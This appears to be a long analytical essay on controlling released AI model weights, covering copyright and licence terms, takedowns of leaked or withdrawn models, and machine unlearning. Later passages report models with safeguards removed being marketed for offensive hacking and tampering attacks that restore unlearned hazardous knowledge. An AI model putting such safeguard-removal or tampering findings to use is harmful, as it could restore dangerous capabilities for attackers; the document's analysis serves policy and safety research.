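*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) makes the fullest case against copyright in model weights. American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office has refused to register pictures that an AI system made from a prompt, because the person who wrote the prompt did not control how the system carried it out. Henderson and Lemley argue that training is similar, since developers choose the data and the method but an automatic process sets the billions of weights. American law also excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from copyright,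 and weights look more like a working part than expression.

The best reply is an analogy with software. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that copyright covered Apple's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it. People cannot read a file of weights either, and holders copy it whole. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote line by line, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. I think they are right about how weights are made, but a judge could still decide that the developer's choices are enough for authorship. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) argues that high-level control of training might be enough, while noting that the result is often unpredictable. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats the question as open.

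EU law offers a second route, because it gives the makers of databases a separate right that does not depend on authorship. The Kluwer post points out that the EU's Court of Justice has read "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map, so a collection of weights might qualify. But the same court held in 2004 that the right covers investment in gathering existing material, not in creating new material. That makes the argument difficult for weights, because training creates them.

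No court has settled whether a developer owns copyright in its weights, though courts have begun to rule on whether weights contain copies of other people's works. American courts enforce open-source software licences through copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court held that the terms of such a licence can be conditions of the permission to copy, so a person who ignores them infringes the copyright. That reasoning helps a model developer only if the weights are protected by copyright.

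### What a bare contract can do

Someone who clicks "I accept" and downloads Llama from Meta has still promised by contract to delete it if Meta ends the agreement for breach, and Meta could ask a court to enforce that promise. But Henderson and Lemley warn that federal copyright law may override such promises. American courts disagree about whether to enforce a contract that forbids people to copy what copyright leaves free. A ban on building competing models is the term most likely to be overridden, because it resembles a private copyright. A ban on impersonating real people is more likely to be enforced, because it protects something other than the developer's control over copies.

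As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. They found this striking because there were obvious cases to bring. People were using open image models to make sexual pictures of real people without consent, which the licences almost universally forbade, yet San Francisco's City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites used for this. One explanation is the cost of suing. Another is that AI companies collect training data from sites whose terms forbid it, and a company that won a case about its own licence might strengthen those sites' arguments against it.

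Legislators can create a duty that doesn't depend on who owns the weights. California's AI Transparency Act (2024) requires large providers to make their systems able to mark AI-generated content, and to require licensees by contract to keep that ability. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This statutory withdrawal is hard to reconcile with Apache 2.0, under which a provider has promised never to revoke. The provider also has to find out that someone has removed the marking ability from a downloaded copy before the duty to revoke applies.

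### One base model, four holders

Suppose a company publishes a base model on Llama's licence terms. Dara fine-tunes all the model's weights so that it writes travel guides, and uploads the result. Emil merges her model with somebody else's fine-tune of the same base. A software firm downloads Emil's merge and builds a holiday-planning app on it. Then the company discovers that Dara has also been using the model to run a scam, and ends her licence for breach.

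Dara must delete the base model. It is less clear whether she must delete her fine-tune, because under Llama's terms she owns her modifications, and the duty to delete covers only "Llama Materials". But these include any portion of the original model, and a full fine-tune is the original model with its weights slightly changed, so Meta has a good argument that she must delete that too. If she had trained an adapter instead, she might be entitled to keep that small file, but she would have no licensed model to use it with. Google's terms are clearer because they require deletion of "Model Derivatives", which include modified versions and even a separate model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly.

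Emil has done nothing wrong. Under Llama's terms, anyone who uses the weights enters into the agreement with Meta, so the natural reading is that Emil has his own licence and Dara's breach does not end it. The same goes for the software firm. The company has removed one person's right to use the model, but other people can still lawfully use the scammer's fine-tune.

It would be different if Emil broke the terms himself, because merging does not dilute the base model. Call the base weights *B*, Dara's changes *D* and the other person's changes *E*. If Emil averages the two fine-tunes, he gets:

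½(*B* + *D*) + ½(*B* + *E*) = *B* + ½*D* + ½*E*

The merge contains half of each change but all of the base. If Emil still had Dara's file and the base, he could remove her contribution by subtracting ½*D*. Subtracting *B* would not leave a working model, so if his licence to the base ends, he will probably have to give up the whole merge.

If the firm downloaded the merge and has kept to the terms, it can keep using it. If it was sending requests to Emil's server instead, the app stops working when he switches the server off. The firm's customers can keep their holiday plans in either case, because under the Gemma terms Google claims no rights in outputs, and outputs do not count as derivatives.

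Now suppose Dara had left the licence out of her upload, and Emil never saw any terms. If copyright covers weights, Emil has been copying without permission from the start, and the company can demand that he stop without first ending a licence. If copyright doesn't cover them, he owes the company nothing, because he never promised it anything. Google can't make a contract with someone who has no reason to know the contract exists, even though it wrote the Gemma terms to apply "regardless of the source" of the file.

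### Two disputes over derived models and banned uses

In June 2024 Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a non-commercial licence, with a paid licence for commercial work. Within days Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, temporarily banned models based on it. The site's operators worried that the terms gave Stability AI too much power over fine-tunes, and perhaps even over models trained on images that Stable Diffusion 3 had generated. Henderson and Lemley record that the terms let users own their outputs, but users might still have to delete a fine-tune after months of work.

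In July, Stability AI replaced the licence with one that allowed free commercial use by anyone with annual revenue below $1 million. The company also promised not to ask people to delete images, fine-tunes or other derived products as long as they obeyed the law and its terms, even if it went out of business. It had to make this promise to win back people who had stopped building on the model because the licence might be revoked, although it had not tried to revoke anything.

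Chinese military researchers' use of Llama was a clear breach of Meta's terms, but Meta had no practical remedy. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to build ChatBIT, a military tool meant to gather and process intelligence. Meta's acceptable use policy banned military uses, and the company said that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised.

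Under its current termination clause, Meta could tell the academy that its licence has ended and that it must delete its copies. The academy could ignore the message. The terms send disputes to California courts, which have no practical way to search a military laboratory in China. A few days after the report, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security. The ban had been most effective against American defence contractors, which had a reason to wait for that permission because they have lawyers and assets in the United States.

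### Terms that disappear between models and apps

The people in both disputes knew which licence applied, but many holders further down the chain probably do not. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counts 162 types of licence on Hugging Face and tracks how they change between a model and the models people make from it. The changes tend to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Seven of the eight licences that most consistently appear at the start of such a chain are Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL licences, which contain a list of banned uses or a way to end permission.

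In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) at Queen's University in Canada traced models into the software that uses them. They collected data on 1.6 million models and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes". They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for Python programs that loaded one of these models, and checked that each program used the model instead of mentioning it in a comment. This left 136,375 code repositories. Only 0.4% of the links from models with a special machine-learning licence led to a repository with a licence of that kind. The researchers judged that 35.5% of all the links from a model to an app (128,568 of 362,424) broke the model's licence.

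That last figure depends heavily on the rules for deciding what counts as a breach. When the researchers applied two older sets of rules to the same links, they found breaches in 1.1% and 3.2%. The older rules ignore the special terms of AI licences, so they surely miss some breaches. But the new rules may count some links that aren't breaches. A program can load Llama by name from Hugging Face without containing a copy of it, and its author may put their own code under the MIT licence without claiming that MIT covers Llama. Even so, someone who sees only "MIT" on the program has no warning that the model it loads could come with a duty to delete.

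Permissive licences get lost too, although they require very little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by some of the same researchers, examined 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and app all carried an MIT, Apache or BSD label. Of the 4,077 models, 95.8% lacked the licence text. Among apps that used a model with its full licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. By contrast, 74.2% of the apps had both a licence text and a copyright notice for their own code.

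These licences require people who pass on a copy to keep the licence text and notices, so Jewitt and colleagues warn that careless reuse may fall outside the permission. An Apache licence is irrevocable, but a developer might still argue that a particular holder never met the conditions for having one. That argument would be awkward for a developer that had left the licence text out of its own upload, and it again requires copyright in the weights.

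The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, advises businesses to trace the licensing history of any model they got through an intermediary, and to plan for changes in its terms or availability. A large company can afford to do this, but Emil, who merges models at home, is more likely to trust the licence label on the model's page. A developer that wanted him to stop would first have to tell him that it had made part of his model.

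## What happened when leaked or released models were taken down

A developer can write to the websites that host the files instead of tracing Emil and everyone like him. In a takedown, a hosting site removes a file or page after somebody sends it a notice. The developer doesn't need to know who downloaded the file or have a contract with them. But their saved copies keep working, so even a flawless takedown withdraws the file only from future downloaders at that site.

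Developers usually request takedowns under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law. The copyright owner tells the site which file infringes its rights. A site that removes the file promptly avoids liability for what its user uploaded. The user can send a counter-notice, and the site then normally restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. This process helps AI developers, whose copyright in weights is uncertain, because no judge reviews the claim before the site removes the file.

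### LLaMA, from February to July 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, its first Llama models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes how torrents of the files soon multiplied. One person asked Meta to add the torrent link to its GitHub page for the project.

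A torrent splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads pieces also sends them to others. No central server holds the file, so there is no host to send a takedown notice to. The file stays available as long as the people sharing it have all the pieces between them. LLaMA came in four sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, all four total about 236 GB, which takes a little over five hours to download on a 100-megabit connection.

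A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and defended the release strategy. Hugging Face removed copies that users had uploaded. Meta (2023) then asked GitHub, in a notice dated 20 March, to act against llama-dl, a repository (a project's folder of files) with a script for downloading the weights. Meta named only that repository but said that "all or most of the forks" (other users' copies of it) infringed to the same extent. GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 repositories.

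The script's disappearance made LLaMA less convenient to get, but the torrents continued. By then people had also built a good deal on the model. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run the smaller versions on a laptop. Three days later a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a fine-tune of the smallest version. At the end of the month another group of university researchers released Vicuna, and tried to respect Meta's terms by publishing only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's:

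Vicuna's weights = LLaMA's weights + published differences

The addition required a copy of LLaMA, but a leaked copy worked as well as an approved one. Academic teams could get the weights from Meta legitimately, so it is hard to say how much of this work depended on the leak.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, and allowed commercial use. A Hugging Face user later wrote that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak. The timing is consistent with that claim, but Meta had already described the first Llama release as "democratizing access", and may have widened access even without the leak.

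Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the leak had left Meta "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. This is a serious objection to takedowns in general, because universities and companies with lawyers will obey a notice but a scammer with a torrent will not. Meta's next release largely removed the problem by giving honest users a newer model they could use lawfully.

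### The NovelAI and Miqu leaks

In early October 2022, an intruder stole the image models of NovelAI, a subscription service owned by Anlatan that generates stories and anime-style pictures. The files soon spread by torrent. Anlatan was still trying to have copies removed on 12 November, according to notices that users collected in a Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"). In one notice, Anlatan told Google that someone was distributing the leaked weights through a notebook, a program that runs on Google's servers.

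Anything V3.0, the subject of that discussion, was a popular model that many users believed was partly a merge of NovelAI's weights. If they were right, a person could use Anlatan's model without knowing about the leak. Anlatan could much more easily find a notebook that advertised leaked files in its title than prove what had gone into a merge.

When one of Mistral's models leaked in January 2024, the French company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, did not demand its removal. On about 28 January, a user called Miqu Dev posted the model on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. Its format and high scores made people suspect that it came from Mistral. VentureBeat reported that Mensch soon confirmed this, saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, which Mistral had trained further from Meta's Llama 2. Mensch left a comment on the page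 suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

Someone asked Hugging Face to remove the model out of respect for Mistral, in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*. One user replied that the person could report their ethical considerations "to my download folder". Another promised to upload the file again if it was taken down, and a third was already sharing it by torrent. Some of this was probably bravado, but only one user had to follow through for the model to remain available after a takedown.

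Mistral had supplied its customer with a quantized copy and had watermarked it. A watermark can help a developer work out whose copy leaked, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the file. Another user soon converted the weights back to a higher-precision format, which makes a model easier to modify although it can't restore the detail that quantization removed. Others built on the conversion. The page for *miqu 1 103b GGUF* gives the recipe for one of these models, which stacks three overlapping blocks of the original's 80 layers, the successive stages of its computation:

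layers 1–40, then 21–60, then 41–80 = 120 layers

The page credits Mistral and urges readers to use the company's newer official models, so Mensch got some of the attribution he had asked for. He probably lost little by leaving an old model online. Removing it would have required Mistral to send notices about the original page, the conversion and every model made from either.

### Developers that deleted their own pages

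Microsoft released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. Its researchers had skipped the company's required toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or other harmful text. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

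Microsoft had published the weights under the irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence, so the people sharing copies had permission to do so. Without their cooperation, Microsoft could only delete its own pages. If it had sent copyright notices, it would have been accusing people of infringement for doing what its licence allowed.

OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, began hosting WizardLM-2 almost as soon as it came out. After the developer withdrew the model, OctoAI kept offering it under a more generic name and labelled it experimental. OctoAI also ran its own version of the missing toxicity test and published the results.

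On 26 April the GitHub user ethanc8 (2024) posted *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, a list of copies, and asked anyone with others on their hard disk to upload them. The user warned that they had not checked whether the listed copies matched the originals. People who rely on mirrors often face this problem. They can compare a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the original's, but only if someone trustworthy recorded the original hash before the page disappeared.

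In August 2024, Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image models, almost two years after publishing it. Other people had copies and a licence that let them share the model, and a mirror soon appeared on Hugging Face under a new account. But many programs downloaded the model automatically from Runway's page, and these stopped working on any computer that hadn't already saved it. Fixing them took a one-line change to the address, but people running old programs that were no longer maintained may have stopped using them.

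Microsoft seems to have removed released models again in 2026, this time Mage-Flow, a family of image models with 4 billion parameters. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reports that the official pages disappeared and users began sharing mirrors, but it is an unsigned news digest and so a weak source.

### Claude Code and 8,100 repositories

The largest of these takedowns involved the code and prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on a programmer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on a server. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains that the file led to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files, which people copied across GitHub within hours. No model weights leaked, so anyone who wanted to use the code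 still needed a model to connect it to.

Anthropic withdrew the faulty update and sent GitHub a copyright notice the same day. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, the notice named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Most of those takedowns resulted from how GitHub handled that one notice, although Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, gives the impression that Anthropic sent thousands.

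GitHub's rule on forks was meant to protect users. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub promised to stop disabling forks automatically when it acted on the original, unless the notice explicitly included them. For a network of more than 100 repositories, though, it accepts a statement that all or most of the forks infringe equally. Meta made that statement in 2023, and Anthropic (2025) made it in a notice of 10 March 2025, a few weeks after an earlier leak of Claude Code. That notice took down 438 repositories. Including the same statement in the 2026 notice increased its effect about eightyfold.

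Many of the 8,100 disabled repositories contained no leaked code. Some were forks of the public Claude Code repository, which Anthropic maintains and where it invites bug reports and fixes. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a developer, Theo, whose fork held only his edit to a set of instructions, and another whose fork contained examples and documentation. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* normally gives users a chance to fix a problem before they lose access, but not when the copyright owner claims that the entire repository infringes, as Anthropic's lawyer had. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had not intended to affect legitimate forks. Anthropic narrowed its request to the copies it had named, and GitHub restored the others within days.

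By then people had begun rewriting the program. Within hours of the leak, a developer used a rival company's AI system to rewrite it in Python, another programming language. The law firm Bean, Kinney & Korman notes that this project, claw-code, gained over 100,000 endorsements on GitHub in a day. Its developer called it a "clean-room" rewrite. In a traditional clean room, the people who write the new program have never seen the old one, but this developer had started from the leaked source.

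Copyright covers the way a program is written but not the method behind it, so a rewrite that takes only the method may be lawful. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, reported that the Python version stayed online after the takedowns. Anthropic also faced the difficulty that American courts require a human author, while heise online's *Claude Code Leak* cites reports that Claude itself wrote about 90% of the code. A careful rewrite used to take a team months, which gave the owner time to act, but an AI system did most of this one overnight, and nobody had to hide it. For model weights, the closest equivalent to such a rewrite is distillation.

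In another 2026 incident, an unnamed group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating, according to Gizmodo. The group had access to the hosted model but not its weights, so Anthropic could revoke that access.

| What people copied | Who tried to withdraw it, and how | How fast | What remained |
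|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image models (2022) | Anlatan, by copyright notices to Google | Still sending notices about five weeks after the leak | Torrents, and possibly merges under other names |
| LLaMA (2023) | Meta, by a copyright notice to GitHub; Hugging Face also removed copies | Notice 17 days after the torrent link appeared | Torrents, fine-tunes and software for running the model |
| Miqu (2024) | Nobody; Mistral suggested attribution | No removal | The original page, a higher-precision copy and larger models built from it |
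| WizardLM-2 (2024) | Microsoft, by deleting its own pages | A few hours after release | Lawful copies on the same two sites, and a commercial service |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2024) | Runway, by deleting its own page | Almost two years after release | Lawful copies, a mirror and many fine-tunes |
| Claude Code's source (2026) | Anthropic, by withdrawing the update and sending GitHub a copyright notice | The same day | Scattered copies, and rewrites in other languages |

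### Why copies keep coming back

None of these withdrawals removed every copy, and official reports treat that as the normal outcome. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access". Its report *AI Model Weights* explains that people who have downloaded a model can share it by other means even if Hugging Face removes it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, similarly says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". NTIA concluded that restrictions on access work best on models that developers have not yet widely released.

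A little arithmetic shows how few willing people it takes. Suppose *n* people have the file when it comes down, and each of them independently shares it again with probability *p*. The chance that nobody does is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the probability that a given holder shares the file, is 0.001, the chance that nobody shares it is 37% with 1,000 holders and 0.7% with 5,000. Speed therefore matters a great deal in the first hours. If 100 people download the file every hour, a developer that removes it after three hours leaves 300 holders and has a 74% chance that none of them shares it. After a full day there are 2,400 holders, and the chance is 9%. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 within a few hours but failed to stop copies from spreading, probably because far more than one in a thousand of the enthusiasts who download a new model on its first day share it.

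The formula uses a fixed *p*, but a takedown can change it in either direction. Fear of a lawsuit lowers *p*, and if it fell to 0.0001, the chance that none of 5,000 holders shared the file would rise from 0.7% to 61%. But announcing a takedown can raise *p*, as the reaction to the complaint about Miqu suggests. Holders also don't act independently, because once one good mirror exists, other holders have less reason to make their own.

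File size also affects how well a takedown works. Almost anyone can upload an 8 MB adapter, but sharing a model of several hundred gigabytes takes a fast connection, storage and time. The NTIA points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so legal notices have a better chance of working. A cloud company has a known address and lawyers to handle a notice, and it can cut off a customer. Someone running a small model at home is much harder to reach.

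A mirror may also be worse than the original. Whoever saved the weights may not have saved the recommended settings or the instructions for running the model on particular hardware. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* notes that these often take users the most time, and that compressed versions made by other people are on separate pages. A mirror gets no corrections from the developer, and some copies are malicious. After the Claude Code leak, PiunikaWeb reported on suspicious software packages aimed at developers trying to build the leaked program.

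The formula gives the chance that no new copy appears, which is a very strict test. Suppose a page brings in 1,000 downloads a day, and after a takedown an obscure mirror brings in 20. The developer has failed to remove the model but has prevented 98% of new downloads. Whether that is good enough depends on the reason for withdrawing the model. It would help a lot if a company wants its customers to stop using a faulty model, but much less if the model could help someone attack a hospital, because one determined person among the remaining 20 may be enough.

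### Hugging Face's own rules

Hosting sites can also remove a model for breaking their own rules, without a copyright complaint. They can do this even when the copy was lawfully shared and the developer has no right to demand its removal. Hugging Face's policy, for example, prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

The policy is hard to apply to models that no longer refuse dangerous requests because somebody has removed their safeguards. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating this, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer. In early October, Hugging Face removed one, a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader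 was still on the site in November, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models that other people marketed for attacks in similar terms were also still there. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that one and left the others.

Some of the 6,500 models may not breach the policy, which depends on what a model is designed for. A model that answers every question is not necessarily designed for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that doing so merely "turns a model into an answering machine". That is a fair defence of an altered model with a neutral description, but a much weaker one of a model whose own page says it is for offensive hacking. Hugging Face evidently agreed in at least one case, and may have removed other models without publicity.

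As evidence of the danger, Stokel-Walker cites an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3 turned known browser flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considered offering the finished models to everyone a different matter. A takedown can make the models harder to get for people who lack the skill to remove safeguards, provided the site also applies its rule to the other copies.

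Hugging Face has been inconsistent about politicians too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site had removed models that made the Chinese president sing but left up near-identical ones of President Biden. Hugging Face was banned in China at the time and had called the ban "regrettable". Nobody showed that it removed the models to please Beijing. But when a site doesn't explain its decisions, that suspicion is hard to refute, and people who want a model taken down can't predict whether their requests will succeed.

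### Most people use the front door

The best argument for takedowns is that most people get their models from very few places. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calls Hugging Face the primary global platform for sharing open weights, with more than 2 million models and 1.7 billion unique downloads, an average of about 850 per model. If everyone who downloaded an average model had kept the file, and each had a 0.1% chance of sharing it again, there would be a 43% chance that nobody did. A few famous models account for a large share of the downloads, so a typical model has far fewer than 850. A takedown therefore has a reasonable chance of ending the spread of an obscure fine-tune, but almost no chance of ending the spread of a model like LLaMA.

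GitHub wrote in its comments to the NTIA that even for content posted publicly "the default state is obscurity". A file spreads when a popular site lists it, ranks it and lets programs fetch it by name. Without such a listing, a newcomer has to know that the model exists, find a copy, decide whether to trust it and work out how to run it. Many people will choose another listed model instead, which may be newer and better.

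Programs rely on the same few sites. Jewitt, Li and colleagues, for example, traced many apps back to Hugging Face models. Removing a page can therefore disrupt people who never thought of themselves as having a copy of a model, as Runway's deletion did.

In September 2026 the chip company Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Axios, *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026). Some users responded by looking for alternatives, including torrent-based ones. If many of them leave, a takedown at Hugging Face will affect fewer people than it does now.

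## Removing one person's contribution from a trained model

A takedown removes a whole file, but someone whose recordings make up a millionth of a model's training data is unlikely to get the whole model removed, and may only want their own part taken out. Deleting that part is much harder than deleting a row from a database, because each training example slightly changes a great many weights and every later change depends on the earlier ones. Pistilli and Trevelin note that a person's "digital trace" stays in the model's parameters after they withdraw consent.

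Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Researchers and companies use the term for several procedures of very different strength.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The most reliable procedure is to delete the person's data and train a new model from scratch on the rest. Even this doesn't produce one correct file, because training involves chance. The weights start at random values and the computer shuffles the data, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define success by comparing probabilities. Let *T* be any set of possible models, such as all those that can complete Renata's home address. Unlearning is exact if, for every *T*:

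Pr[unlearned model is in *T*] = Pr[retrained model is in *T*]

The retrained model here is one that never had the person's data. Approximate unlearning allows the two probabilities to differ a little. In the formal version that Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) use in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, two small numbers, ε and δ, set the limit:

Pr[unlearned model is in *T*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[retrained model is in *T*] + δ

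The same limit must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one model than under the other. Methods with a proven limit are called certified. Most methods for large language models have no such proof, and their developers adjust the weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers.

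An output filter does less than either kind of unlearning. It blocks some of a model's replies before the user sees them but leaves the weights unchanged. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs, and warn that neither guarantees the other. A filter also has to recognise what it blocks, so a company that filters out Renata's voice must keep some record of how she sounds. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the filter.

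Removing data from a model's training set may not stop the model from producing similar output. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image model, trained it without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Mickey appeared in its training data only in people's own photographs, but Bogen and colleagues show that the model can still draw him. Similarly, a speech model retrained without Renata's recordings might still imitate her if a user supplies a short clip of her voice.

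### Splitting the data before training

Retraining a large model for each person who asks would be ruinously expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which a developer has to adopt before training begins:

1. Divide the training data into *S* parts, called shards, so that each record is in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing anything between them.
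3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save the weights before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a question, ask all *S* models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

A developer can split the training data into shards, train a separate model on each, and save checkpoints as each shard's slices are added in turn. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held their data, starting from the last checkpoint before their slice was added and leaving their data out. This removes their contribution exactly, because the other models never trained on it.

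The saving depends on how many people ask. A random request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so *K* requests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*)

If 10 removal requests fall at random across 20 shards, the developer has to retrain about 8 shards on average (20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)), which is 40% of the work of a full retraining. With 60 requests, it has to retrain about 19 shards, so sharding saves almost no work. Bourtoule and colleagues also found in their experiments that the gains ended at about three requests per shard. Slicing speeds up the retraining of a shard by at most 1.5 times on average for a single request.

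Splitting the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each made removing 8 records from a model of shopping habits 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and removing 18 records from a model that reads house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task with a thousand kinds of object, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times. The correct label appeared among the model's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often, because each small model had seen too few examples of each object. Starting from a model already trained on public data greatly reduced this loss, but it doesn't help someone whose data is in that first model.

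SISA suits large language models badly because they depend on learning from enormous amounts of text, and with 20 shards each model would get only a twentieth of it. The developer would also have to run all 20 models for every reply. One person's words may be in many shards, because other people quote and repost them. Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that people ask for the removal of about one record in a million. At that rate, a billion documents would lead to 1,000 requests, far more than 20 shards can handle. A developer also can't add SISA after training a model. Bogen and colleagues give the largest Llama 3 model as an example of one that nobody can now make compatible with such methods.

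The idea works better for small additions to a model. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) extends it to fine-tuning methods, such as adapters, that train only a small number of weights. If a company keeps each voice actor's recordings in a separate adapter, deleting Renata's adapter unlearns her recordings exactly, provided the base model never learned from them.

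### Changing the weights afterwards

For a large model that already exists, developers normally use an approximate method. The oldest of these, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Ordinary training changes the weights to make the training text more probable, and gradient ascent changes them to make the unwanted text less probable. Because nothing stops this from damaging the rest of the model, developers usually combine it with ordinary training on text they want to keep, and try to make this difference as small as possible:

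(error on text to keep) − (error on unwanted text)

The second term has no upper limit, so the method can keep raising the error on the unwanted text long after the model has stopped reproducing it. This can ruin the model's general ability to write.

Other methods change a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from a text before producing an answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that unwanted text produces numbers pointing in a random direction, while other text produces nearly the same numbers as before. Representation rerouting pushes the numbers for unwanted text away from their original direction. Editing methods try to identify the weights that matter most for a fact and change only those.

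Researchers score these methods on how much unwanted material is gone and how well the model still works. One common test, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. TOFU asks about invented authors, whom a model can know only from its training, and MUSE uses news articles and books. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, combine the two goals into one score:

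(fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

Representation rerouting reduced a model's accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, where guessing would give 25%, and reduced its general ability by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unlearning is almost perfect by this measure, with a score of (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96 out of 1.

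### Whether the material comes back after more training

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and saved 65 versions. They then tried to restore the knowledge in each version with 11 attacks. Five attacks used only prompts, which any user of a hosted model could write. The other six changed the model's weights or the values it computes as it runs, which normally requires a copy of the model. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions for the original model and four of the methods.

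| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself | Conversation score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

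Representation rerouting held up well against prompts, but most of the removed knowledge returned when researchers could change the model's weights. Fine-tuning could undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. TAR resisted fine-tuning, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. An unlearned model can therefore be fairly safe on a developer's server but unsafe once people can download it.

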